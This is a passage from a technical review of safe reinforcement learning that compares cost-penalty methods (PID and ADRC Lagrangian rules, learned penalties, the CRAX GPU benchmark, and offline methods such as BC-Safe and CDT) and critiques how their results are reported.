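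The study is therefore good evidence that a ranking at one cost limit may not hold at another, but it doesn't show whether a well-tuned PID rule is better than a well-tuned plain one. Almost all of its experiments used PPO. In a small extra test on the circling task, with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds, PPO had a better trade-off between return and cost than SAC. If SAC also does worse when the penalty is fixed, a badly adjusted penalty can't be the whole explanation for SAC-Lagrangian's poor results in SafeOR-Gym.

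Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or more limits, with at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. Their suggestions include 15 and 40 for the goal task, 50 and 150 for the button task, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. They do not suggest the 2019 limit of 25 for any of the eight tasks.

### A pass that nearly half the runs would fail

In the Hopper row with a limit of 25, the plain rule passes with an average cost of 24.54. But its standard deviation across the ten runs is 6.23, so the limit is only 0.07 standard deviations above the average (0.46/6.23). If run costs are normally distributed, about 47% of runs would exceed the limit.

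The PID rule fails in the same row, with an average of 26.56 and a standard deviation of 15.69. By the same calculation, about 54% of its runs would exceed the limit. Under the benchmark, one method counts as safe and the other as unsafe, although a single training run with either would have close to even odds of exceeding the limit. These odds are approximate, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation and the costs of runs need not follow a bell curve, but that uncertainty does not strengthen the case that the passing method is safe.

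The result is even closer to the limit on the button task, where the PID rule wins with an average cost of 24.85 against a limit of 25. The standard deviation is 8.39, which implies that about 49% of runs would exceed the limit.

One remedy, which Spoor and colleagues raise as a possibility, is to train with a stricter limit than the policy has to meet. For 95% of Hopper runs to stay within 25, the average cost would have to be about 25 − 1.645 × 6.23 = 14.8, assuming the spread stayed the same. Hopper's frontier is steep in that region, so the extra safety would reduce return considerably. Another option is to train several policies, test each one on new episodes, and discard those over the limit. That works if training happens in a simulator, but on a real robot the discarded policies would already have caused damage during training.

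The simplest improvement to a benchmark is to report the share of runs that exceed the limit next to the average cost. This requires no new experiments, and it would have shown that these two Hopper results are almost the same.

### Can a fixed penalty do the whole job?

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) argued for replacing the separate cost and the limit with a suitable penalty in the reward. A designer would only have to say which states are unsafe, and the agent would work out the size of the penalty.

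They use a small example to show how a penalty can be too small. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches an end state. The goal is two steps away and an unsafe end state is one step away. If the agent loses only the usual point for entering the unsafe state, the best policy is to enter it immediately, because the episode then ends with −1 instead of −2. Any penalty larger than 2 makes the goal the better choice.

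Their general formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

> R_unsafe = min(R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / K)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy that eventually finishes could take to reach an end state. K measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a fully predictable environment and approaches 0 as outcomes become random. In the example, D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives (−1 − 0) × 2 = −2. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that under any harsher penalty, the best policy makes unsafe endings as unlikely as possible. They also state that any milder penalty leads to an unsafe policy. That seems too strong, since in a random version of their own example a milder penalty was sometimes enough.

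An agent can't calculate D or K without knowing its environment, so the practical algorithm uses the agent's own predictions. It tracks the lowest and highest total reward the agent has predicted from any state, and takes the difference as the penalty. If the lowest is −3 and the highest is 2, the penalty for hitting a hazard is 5 points. This adds a few lines of code to an ordinary RL algorithm.

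They added this penalty to TRPO and compared it with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on a modified Safety Gym task in which touching a hazard ends the episode. Across ten seeds, the learned penalty greatly reduced the share of episodes that ended in a collision. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian still crashed often, but collected more reward than the new method because the task rewards moving towards the goal.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the baselines' cost limit to zero because it worked best. It was also the only sensible choice among the usual limits, since an episode that ends at the first collision can't have a cost above 1 and would always satisfy a limit of 25. With a limit of zero, λ should keep rising as long as there are any collisions, so TRPO-Lagrangian's failure is surprising. Perhaps λ rose too slowly, in which case a larger step size for it would have made the baseline stronger.

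The advantage shrank on the original version of the task, where the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on. The learned penalty still gave a lower cost than the baselines with a cost limit of 25, but the robot struggled to earn reward. The theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge. A robot penalised heavily at every step in a hazard has a strong reason to stay well away from all hazards, even when the goal lies between two.

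A fixed penalty of this kind also cannot represent a tolerable level of cost. It pushes the agent towards the fewest possible accidents, which is right when the accident is a fall from a cliff but probably not when it is a scuffed wheel. Some fixed weight may produce a cost that the designer can accept, but, as Ray and colleagues objected, nobody knows which one before training. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right weight ten times larger.

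To deal with this, they proposed rescaling the update so that reward and cost influence the policy equally at λ = 1. Spoor and colleagues used this rescaling, but at a limit of 25 the best fixed weight still varied from 0.73 on the box task to 4.33 on the button task. For Hopper it was 1.11 at a limit of 25 and 0.07 at a limit of 400. They needed 250 runs per task to find these weights. With the chosen weight, cost still exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 comparisons, and the average return on Ant at a limit of 25 was −2,602, compared with more than 3,300 for each rule that adjusts the weight.

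This is a strong case for an adjustable penalty when the cost limit is known. When it isn't, a sweep over fixed weights has an advantage, because one sweep shows roughly what return is available at every cost, whereas an adjustable rule needs a new set of runs for each limit. A designer with no particular reason to choose a limit of 25 may do better to look at the full tradeoff between return and cost first.

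### Violations down by up to 74%

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replaced PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a newer technique from control engineering. They report that it reduces the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%.

The method makes two changes. First, it doesn't demand that the cost meet the limit at once. It sets a moving target r that starts at the current cost and glides down to the limit. Second, it continuously estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than the penalty, such as noise or a shift in the policy, and corrects for it. Together these give

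> λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(C − r) + ωk_p ∫(C − r) dt + (k_d + ω)(C′ − r′) − r″

where C′ and r′ are rates of change, r″ is the rate of change of r′, k_p and k_d are gains, and ω sets how quickly the estimate adapts. The algorithm chooses ω itself from the costs it observes. The user still has to choose k_p, k_d and the speed of the moving target, which makes three settings, as many as PID has.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the PID rule is a special case of this formula. But if the target is simply the limit, r′ and r″ are zero and only a proportional, an integral and a derivative term remain, so ADRC without the moving target is itself a PID rule whose strengths depend on ω. Zhang and colleagues tested this version with PPO on a task in which a racing car drives to goals. The cost was over the limit for 65% of training, compared with 33% for the full method and 79% for PID, so the moving target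 accounts for most of the improvement. The rest is the difference between two PID-like rules with different settings, and better settings for the baseline might have removed it. A PID rule with the same moving target would have been the most informative baseline.

The 74% comes from one of the sensitivity tests, which varied only the new method's settings. Zhang and colleagues tried three values of k_p on the racing car task, and the best one gave a violation rate of 20.4%, which is 74% lower than the 79.3% for the single PID setting in the same table. The 89% and the 67% come from the same two rows. The headline figures therefore compare the best of several ADRC settings with one PID setting, on the same task used to choose the best ADRC setting.

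Their main comparison gives a more realistic picture. It combines the three rules with four RL algorithms on two tasks. The table shows the percentage of training during which the cost was over the limit:

| Algorithm | Box, PID | Box, ADRC | Racing car, PID | Racing car, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62.4 | 42.2 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| TRPO | 44.8 | 29.1 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| DDPG | 52.4 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
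| TD3 | 70.5 | 40.6 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

ADRC has the lower violation rate in all eight comparisons, with reductions that range from 3% to 42% and average about 24%. But some of the standard deviations are as large as the gaps. For PPO on the racing car task, for example, they are 25 points for PID and 22 for ADRC. On the same task, the plain rule with TRPO has a violation rate of 64% in this comparison and 87% in the sensitivity test, so a baseline's score can shift by more than most of the improvements.

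These tables leave out the return, so in the box and racing car tasks a policy that did nothing would score perfectly on every measure shown. Zhang and colleagues describe the rewards as competitive based on learning curves, and they report final rewards for a swimming robot. On that task, ADRC with PPO earned slightly less than PID (29.4 against 30.1) at a lower cost, and ADRC with TRPO earned more (36.3 against 28.7).

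### An adaptive and a fixed multiplier on the same weights

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested their refinement more carefully and found a smaller effect. They train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on records of another agent gradually learning many tasks. After deployment, the transformer's weights stay fixed, and it improves at a new task from one episode to the next by using its history so far. The existing method, Safe AD, also gives the network its remaining cost budget as an input.

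Their addition, A-Lag, predicts the immediate cost of each action and makes costly actions less likely:

> new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost)

If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, setting λ to 1 lowers the probability of the second from 50% to 27%. A-Lag adjusts λ during deployment instead of training. It updates λ after each episode by the plain rule, with the episode's budget as the limit.

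Kwon and colleagues compared Safe AD with three versions of A-Lag that share the same trained weights and differ only in the multiplier. The table gives the percentage of episodes that went over budget, averaged over three seeds:

| Task | Safe AD | A-Lag, λ = 0 | A-Lag, fixed λ | A-Lag, adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 22.9 | 20.9 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| PointGoal | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
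| CarGoal | 20.7 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 16.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.3 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 15.8 |
| Ant | 35.6 | 21.0 | 17.4 | 18.4 |

The Ant row shows why the shared weights matter. A-Lag went over budget 17.2 percentage points less often than Safe AD, but 14.6 of those points were already there with the multiplier at zero. Both networks have the same training objective for choosing actions, so most of the gap probably comes from chance differences between training runs. The adaptive multiplier contributed only the other 2.6 points, and it raised the average cost from 3.5 to 4.1 because the episodes that went over budget did so by more. Comparing A-Lag with Safe AD alone would have overstated the multiplier's benefit on Ant and hidden a small benefit on HalfCheetah.

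The adaptive multiplier reduced violations on three tasks compared with a fixed one, tied on PointGoal and did slightly worse on Ant. The largest improvement was on CarGoal, where violations fell from 18.7% to 16.4%, but the robot also reached its goal less often, in 46.1% of the final episodes instead of 48.4%.

Kwon and colleagues chose the fixed multiplier properly, but by a stricter rule than they used for the adaptive one. They tried eight values on training tasks and took the one with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. On CarGoal no value qualified, so they took the one that came closest. They used the same sweep to set a ceiling for the adaptive multiplier, but this time allowed the return to fall by up to a quarter. As a result, the adaptive penalty was often much larger. On HalfCheetah the fixed value was 0.3, while the adaptive multiplier's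 average peaked at 2.5 or more on the training tasks. Some of the adaptive version's advantage may therefore come from the size of the penalty rather than from adjusting it. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they did not test a fixed multiplier of the same average size.

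## Seven safe RL methods re-run in 2026 on a faster simulator

Spoor and colleagues used about 57,000 CPU-core hours to compare three ways of setting one penalty on eight tasks. Few groups have the computing power to do that for every method in the field, which is one reason so many safe RL comparisons use two to five seeds and little tuning. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation onto a graphics processor (GPU), which made it possible to test seven safety methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten seeds each.

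### A year of training in two weeks

Researchers usually simulate the robot on ordinary processors and train the network on a GPU, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data. *Craftax* (2024), a game benchmark, avoids this by writing its environment in JAX, a library that compiles Python code for GPUs, so the whole training loop runs on the GPU. CRAX does the same for the MuJoCo physics simulator. On three tasks it reached between 340,000 and about a million steps per second, while Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 on the same machine. The gain comes from simulating thousands of robots at once, and Safety-Gymnasium is faster when there are only a few.

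Each run lasts 500 million steps, 50 times as long as the runs for Safety Gym's simpler robots. Running eight algorithms on 24 combinations of task and level, with ten seeds each, takes 1,920 runs and 960 billion steps. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that this takes two weeks on one GPU, compared with nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. The year is a cautious estimate because it corresponds to a 25-fold speed-up, the lowest in the measured range of 25 to 180 times.

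In three of the tasks, a small Point robot drives to goals (Goal), pushes a block to a target (Push) or circles a point (Circle) while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. A humanoid has to walk below a speed limit (Velocity) or under a low ceiling (Height). A two-legged walker steps around hazard zones (Pathway), and a jointed arm reaches for targets between hazards (Reach). A six-legged spider has to walk while keeping two, three or four feet off the ground, depending on the level (Lift). A policy counts as safe if its average cost is below 25.

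### Eight algorithms

Plain PPO ignores cost. PPO-Cost subtracts the cost from the reward at each step with a fixed weight of 1. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight using the plain rule, and PPO-PID adjusts it using the PID rule. PPO-Sauté gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an input.

*CRPO* (2020) updates the policy without a penalty weight. Each update aims to raise reward if the measured cost is within the limit, and to lower cost otherwise.

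P3O penalises only the predicted excess over the limit:

> maximise PPO's objective − κ × max(0, predicted cost − d)

Once the cost is below the limit, the agent gains nothing by reducing it further. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proved that any κ at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier gives the same solution as the constrained problem, but too large a κ magnifies errors in the predicted cost. The version in CRAX raises κ in steps of 10% when the cost is too high and can lower it again, so in practice it resembles an adjustable multiplier.

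FOCOPS, by Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, starts by working out what the ideal new policy would be:

> new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp((A − λA_C) / τ)

A and A_C are the action's advantages for return and cost, as in CPO, and a larger τ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this ideal policy. Suppose two actions are equally likely, one with advantages of +1 for return and +2 for cost, the other with −1 and −2. With τ at 1.5, the riskier action's probability rises to 79% if λ is 0, stays at 50% if λ is 0.5 and falls to 21% if λ is 1. FOCOPS adjusts λ by the plain rule, so it is also a Lagrangian method, but it updates the policy differently.

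### Eight wins or 96% safe

A method wins a combination of task and level if it has the highest reward among the methods that are safe there. These are the totals over all 24:

| Method | Wins | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% |

P3O leads on wins and PPO-Lagrangian leads on safety. PPO-Lagrangian's single failure was an average cost of 25.3 on the easiest version of Circle.

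Counting wins exaggerates P3O's lead, because a close second counts for nothing. When the published scores of P3O and PPO-Lagrangian are compared directly by the same rule, P3O wins on 14 combinations and loses on 9, and both methods exceed the limit on the remaining one. P3O is still clearly ahead, but the result is much less lopsided than 8 to 2.

The safety percentages have the opposite fault, since a robot that did nothing would pass almost everywhere. On the hardest version of Goal, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 7.0 and P3O earned 56.0, and both stayed within the limit. Twelve of FOCOPS's 20 passes came on the four walking tasks, where it often barely moved. On Lift, FOCOPS never earned more than 0.4, while P3O earned 16.6 at the first level. At the third level, P3O's reward of 0.1 counts as one of its eight wins because every other safe method earned 0.0, though P3O did not solve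 the task.

PPO's two wins came on the easiest version of Height and the middle version of Pathway. Its average costs there were 20.2 and 21.8, both under the limit, so these tasks could not test a safety mechanism. The same is true of the easiest version of Pathway, where PPO's cost was 15.0, although P3O earned more reward.

On the easiest version of Height, where the limit was slack, PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793 and PPO earned 5,230, although PPO-Lagrangian never exceeded the limit during training. Its multiplier starts at zero and should have stayed there, which would make the two algorithms identical. Perhaps this happened because the code compares the cost per step with the limit divided by the full episode length. A humanoid that falls early could then trigger the penalty with a total cost far below 25.

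Some other results depended on tiny differences in cost. If the limit had been 26 and the policies the same, CRPO would have had five wins instead of three and would have been safe in 79% of cases instead of 58%. FOCOPS would have dropped to five wins and PPO-Lagrangian to one. Tomilin and colleagues trained only PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35, so their results don't show how the ranking changes when all the methods train for a different limit.

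The totals also leave out what happened during training. At the first level, on most tasks, P3O broke the limit more than PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, and on Velocity its average excess over all of training was larger than the limit. PPO-PID broke the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method broke it. This supports the original case for the PID rule, which was about swings during training, even though PPO-PID has only one win.

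The best evidence for the newer methods comes from the harder versions of Goal. At the second level, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73.3 and P3O 64.1, against 16.7 for PPO-Lagrangian. But plain PPO earned only 30.0 there with no cost limit. The best unconstrained policy can't earn less than the best constrained one, so PPO must have been far from optimal. PPO-Lagrangian is built on PPO, so some of its deficit may be unrelated to how it handles cost.

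### A setting that has nothing to do with safety

PPO's clip setting, ε, limits how much one update can usefully change the probability of an action. If an action has a 10% probability, raising it improves PPO's objective only up to 13% at ε = 0.3, or 11% at ε = 0.1. CRAX used 0.3 throughout, a default from software whose developers had tuned it for walking robots without safety limits.

Tomilin and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time on the easiest versions of three tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. The table shows the reward at ε = 0.3, then at ε = 0.1. FOCOPS does not use clipping, so it has one score.

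| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 25.3 → 81.2 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 |
| Reach | 38.0 → 108.7 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 112.9 |
| Goal | 33.9 → 37.2 | 34.0 → 37.3 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 36.8 |

On Push, FOCOPS had a large lead over PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O, but changing one general PPO setting put all three far ahead of it. At ε = 0.1, their costs were 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9, respectively. Under CRAX's strict rule, only PPO-Lagrangian, the oldest of these methods, would count as safe, so it would win.

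A setting like this can reverse a ranking because all four methods kept the cost on Push close to 25 at either value of ε. The safety mechanisms therefore worked roughly equally well, and the differences in reward came from how well the rest of each algorithm learned to push a block. Giving every method the same ε did not make the comparison fair, because FOCOPS limits its updates in another way and a bad value of ε hurt only the other methods.

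A setting that all the methods do use can have the same effect. PPO and FOCOPS both get a small bonus for keeping their actions random, which encourages exploration. Raising the bonus's weight from 0.005 to 0.02 took PPO-Lagrangian from 25.3 to 70.1 on Push and cut FOCOPS from 50.3 to 29.3. Neither weight is neutral, so a researcher has to tune the setting separately for each method. Otherwise, the comparison will favour whichever method suits the shared value.

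Tuning also improved FOCOPS. With a weaker pull towards the old policy, it reached 71.2 on Push after 500 million steps, its best result there in any of the sweeps. The other three methods scored higher in 300 million steps. Changing several settings together might improve FOCOPS further. Three seeds are few, but luck is unlikely to explain a gain this large in three methods.

The main results still use ε = 0.3. Three of FOCOPS's six wins were on the three levels of Push, and the sweep casts doubt on at least the win on the first level. Tomilin and colleagues did not sweep the harder levels.

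One CRAX result is almost the reverse of what Zhang, Vuong and Ross found in 2020. In their experiments with a speed-limited humanoid, FOCOPS scored 4,530 and PPO-Lagrangian 471. On the easiest version of Velocity in CRAX, FOCOPS scored 228 and PPO-Lagrangian 2,443. The speed limits, simulators and rewards differ, so only the rankings are comparable, but in each study the better method scored about ten times as much as the other. TRPO-Lagrangian, which also penalizes cost, scored 4,062 in the 2020 experiments, so the penalty can't explain PPO-Lagrangian's low score there. CRAX's sweeps covered no walking tasks, so FOCOPS may have had bad settings for Velocity.

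### How far ten seeds go

To choose the number of seeds, Tomilin and colleagues trained each of the eight algorithms 20 times on the first level of every task. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and much more slowly after that.

These figures average over very different tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Goal and Circle but about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. P3O's two wins at the first level were on Lift and Pathway, where it beat the next-best safe method by 7% and 0.5%. Those leads are too small to establish with ten seeds, and another method could easily have won either task.

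With three seeds, the interval can also be misleadingly narrow. On Reach and Push, it was narrower than with 20 seeds because the first three runs happened to agree, so a researcher who stopped at three would have had no sign of a problem.

PPO-Sauté's only win, on the easiest version of Reach, looks like a more extreme case. Its reward was 176.6 over ten seeds in the main results but 24.8 over three seeds in the sweep, apparently with the same settings and amount of training. P3O's reward on that task was also lower in the sweep, at 31.4 compared with 98.6 in the main results. Chance alone seems an unlikely explanation for PPO-Sauté's gap, because the other seven runs would have needed to average more than plain PPO did. The two experiments may differ in some undocumented way. Either way, PPO-Sauté's win needs a rerun before anyone relies on it.

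### The same method against two versions of its baseline

General training settings also decided the outcome of a comparison in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026). In driving simulators, cost usually appears only when the car hits something. To give PPO-Lagrangian an earlier signal of danger, Tetteh and Fleming added a pretrained vision-language model, which scores how well a picture matches a sentence. The car gets a bonus when the scene resembles descriptions of safe driving, and the Lagrange multiplier rises when the scene resembles descriptions of danger.

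An experiment on a simulated racetrack compared the new method with two versions of PPO-Lagrangian. One used the same training settings as the new method. The other made fewer passes over each batch of experience and started with a slightly different Lagrange multiplier. An episode counts as catastrophic if its cost exceeds 100, four times the limit.

| Method | Runs | Passes per batch | Catastrophic episodes | Average cost |
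|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, unmatched | 3 | 10 | 18.3% | 108.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched | 2 | 40 | 2.5% | 10.7 |
| With vision-language signals | 5 | 40 | 8.0% | 22.1 |

The new method's rate of catastrophic episodes is 10.3 percentage points lower than the unmatched baseline's but 5.5 points higher than the matched baseline's. The matched baseline has only two runs, so the increase is weak evidence that the signals do harm. But reporting only the unmatched baseline could have led to a claim of a large safety gain.

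The racetrack was also a poor test of safety. In 1,000 test episodes of six methods, not including the matched baseline, no car completed even the first of the track's seven stages. Across those six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, so a low cost mostly meant that the car had not gone far.

Other matched controls tested the proposed mechanism. Removing the danger signal from the multiplier update changed the average training cost from 40.2 to 40.7 over three seeds. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the recorded updates without the danger signal, the multiplier changed by less than 0.0004 in every run. None of the scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision, so they gave no warning on this track.

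The encouraging result was on MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% to 19.4% at the hardest setting. That comparison used ten seeds per method, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points. At the easiest setting, with three seeds, catastrophic episodes rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and at the middle setting they did not change detectably. Some of the reduction at the hardest setting may come from cars that hardly drove, since 28.6% of the new method's episodes there had zero cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian.

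Tetteh and Fleming also accidentally obtained an unusually direct measure of chance variation. They trained a second set of MetaDrive agents to test a recalibrated version of the method, but the recalibration never took effect, so the second set repeated the first. The catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7.5 points at the easiest setting, 6.8 at the middle one and 8.2 at the hardest. On the four seeds that both sets used at the hardest setting, the rates differed by 11.5 points, nearly as much as the 12.2-point improvement.

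Reruns on the racetrack diverged as well. The agent with seed 456 had an average cost of 32.6 late in training in one set of runs and 12.1 in another set with identical settings, so it exceeded the limit of 25 only in the first. On an easier version of the track, four of five repeated runs differed in cost by more than a factor of two at some point in training.

Pooling the two sets of MetaDrive runs at the hardest setting gives a catastrophe rate of 22.1% and reduces the improvement from 12.2 points to 9.5. Tetteh and Fleming did not repeat the PPO-Lagrangian runs, and doing so could move the estimate by another 2.7 points in either direction.

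## Learning safety from recorded data: copying safe runs and plain inverse RL

All the safety methods described so far learn by trial and error, so the robot breaks the limit many times before it learns to keep to it. If someone has recorded other agents doing the task, a new policy can learn from the recordings instead. This is offline RL, and the simplest way to do it safely is to throw away the unsafe recordings and copy the rest. In a related problem, nobody has written down what counts as unsafe, and the only clue is that the experts in the recordings avoided it. Simple methods have done well on both problems, although some newer methods now earn clearly more return on the first.

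### Copying only the safe episodes

The usual benchmark is DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym (a similar suite with shorter episodes), and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. It includes more than 75,000 recorded episodes of these tasks, with the reward and cost of every step.

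Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded sensor readings, by maximising

> Σ log π(a | s)

over all recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a. BC-All clones every episode. BC-Safe first drops the episodes whose total cost is over the limit. With a limit of 40, an episode with a cost of 41 goes and one with a cost of 39 stays.

BC-Safe drops whole episodes and not just the bad steps, which matters. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses a setting like the following in a proof. Suppose 20% of the episodes come from a driver who always acts safely, and the rest from a driver who picks the safe action 70% of the time. Safe actions then make up 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of the data. A policy cloned from all the data picks the safe action 76% of the time at each step, so it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 6% of the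 time. If only the episodes without mistakes remain, the cloned policy always picks the safe action.

The recordings suit this method because much of the data comes from agents that were already learning to be safe. Liu and colleagues produced it by training CPO, FOCOPS, several penalty methods and one other safe RL algorithm while raising or lowering the cost limit, and then thinned out near-duplicates. Logs from a careless operator might contain few episodes worth copying.

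### BC-Safe against a transformer

The main rival is the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), introduced by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Much as a language model predicts the next word, CDT predicts the next action from recent readings and actions, the return still to be earned, and the cost still to be incurred. During training, the return and cost come from the recording. At deployment, the user sets a target return and a cost limit, and the cost input drops by one with each unsafe step, so under a limit of 40 it is 37 after three unsafe steps. One network can therefore serve any limit, whereas BC-Safe needs a new policy for each. The paper reported that CDT beat earlier methods by a large margin on both safety and return.

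DSRL tests each method at three cost limits (20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere) with three seeds. It divides cost by the limit, so that 1 is the most a policy may incur, and rescales return by the lowest and highest returns for the task. These are the averages over all 38 tasks, with return first and cost second:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
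|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

BC-Safe is the only method with an average cost under the limit in all three suites. The results in the main text of the DSRL paper differ somewhat because its table covers only 23 of the tasks. In that table, BC-Safe has a lower cost than CDT on Safety-Gymnasium (0.60 against 1.01) and Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.84 against 1.08), but a higher cost on MetaDrive (1.20 against 0.59). BC-Safe also has a lower return than CDT on Safety-Gymnasium (0.27 against 0.48).

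That reversal comes from a single task, the hard road with sparse traffic, where BC-Safe's cost was 3.25 times the limit. The 23-task table includes only three MetaDrive tasks, so one bad result dominates the average. The result is also odd, because BC-Safe's costs were 0.40 and 0.22 on the same road with heavier traffic. Even cloning all the data, including unsafe episodes, gave a cost of only 1.80 on the sparse version. Over all nine driving tasks, BC-Safe is the safer of the two.

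Averaging over limits also hides failures. A policy that always has a cost of 30 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at limits of 20, 40 and 80. Its average is 0.875, which counts as safe even though the policy exceeds the tightest limit by 50%.

BC-Safe's average cost was within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks and CDT's on 21, but CDT had the higher return on 15 of the 18 tasks where both were within it. If safe policies rank above unsafe ones and safe policies are ranked by return, CDT wins 18 tasks and BC-Safe wins 15.

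Some of CDT's failures were narrow, with costs of 1.05 to 1.12. Haroon and Fleming tested whether setting the target cost below the real limit would fix them, using targets down to a fifth of the limit. On the eight Goal and Button tasks they tested, CDT's cost hardly changed and stayed over the limit at every target.

### Why the penalty methods fail on recorded data

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag each add a PID-controlled penalty to an offline algorithm that learns Q-values, which predict the future return of each action. CPQ also learns Q-values and treats unsafe actions as if they lay outside the data. COptiDICE reweights the recordings instead. All four far exceeded the limit in at least one suite. Only BEAR-Lag and CPQ stayed under it on MetaDrive, and both earned almost no reward there.

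A penalty method uses the current policy's cost. In a simulator, it can measure that cost by running the policy. Offline, it has to estimate the cost from other agents' episodes, and the CDT paper explains why errors in that estimate do more harm than errors in estimated return. If the return estimate is too high by the same amount for every action, the best action still ranks first. But the method compares cost with a fixed limit, so a constant error matters there. If the true cost is 60, the limit is 40 and the estimate is 35, the penalty multiplier falls even though the policy is 50% over the limit. Overestimating the cost makes the agent too cautious.

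The same weakness probably hurt DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian on the power-grid tasks, and it is worse here because the agent never gets fresh data to correct the estimate. Tuning may also have contributed, since Liu and colleagues used one set of PID gains for every task and BC-Safe has no penalty to tune.

### What BC-Safe gives up

The biggest weakness of copying safe runs is low return. On MetaDrive the method scored 0.18, less than half the return of either BC-All or CDT, partly because it copies overly cautious safe episodes as readily as good ones. It also needs someone to judge every recorded episode and enough safe episodes to learn from. In the tasks Haroon and Fleming used, between 9% and 52% of the episodes were safe.

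Training only on safe episodes does not guarantee a safe policy. Haroon and Fleming ran BC-Safe with five seeds on 15 DSRL tasks, and it exceeded the cost limit on three. Its average cost was 37 against a limit of 20 on Swimmer, and 33 and 44 against a limit of 25 on two of the Point tasks. Small copying errors add up and take the robot into situations that the safe episodes do not cover. The filter also keeps episodes right up to the limit, which leaves the clone little room for error. Haroon and Fleming estimate that up to 24% of BC-Safe's episodes exceeded the limit, compared with up to 63% for clones trained on all the data.

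### Two methods that keep the filter and add to it

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, proposed TraC, which learns from bad episodes as well as good ones. It sorts the safe episodes by return and labels the top part desirable. All the unsafe episodes, and in some suites the worst of the safe ones, are undesirable. It then gives each episode the score

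> ψ = Σ γᵗ α log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

where π_ref is a clone of all the data and α is a constant. A logistic function turns ψ into a predicted probability that the episode is desirable, and training changes the policy π to make those predictions right. With α and γ at 1, an episode of three actions that have each become 1.5 times as likely scores 3 × log 1.5 ≈ 1.22, for a probability of 77%. Desirable episodes thus become more likely and undesirable ones less so, without any multiplier.

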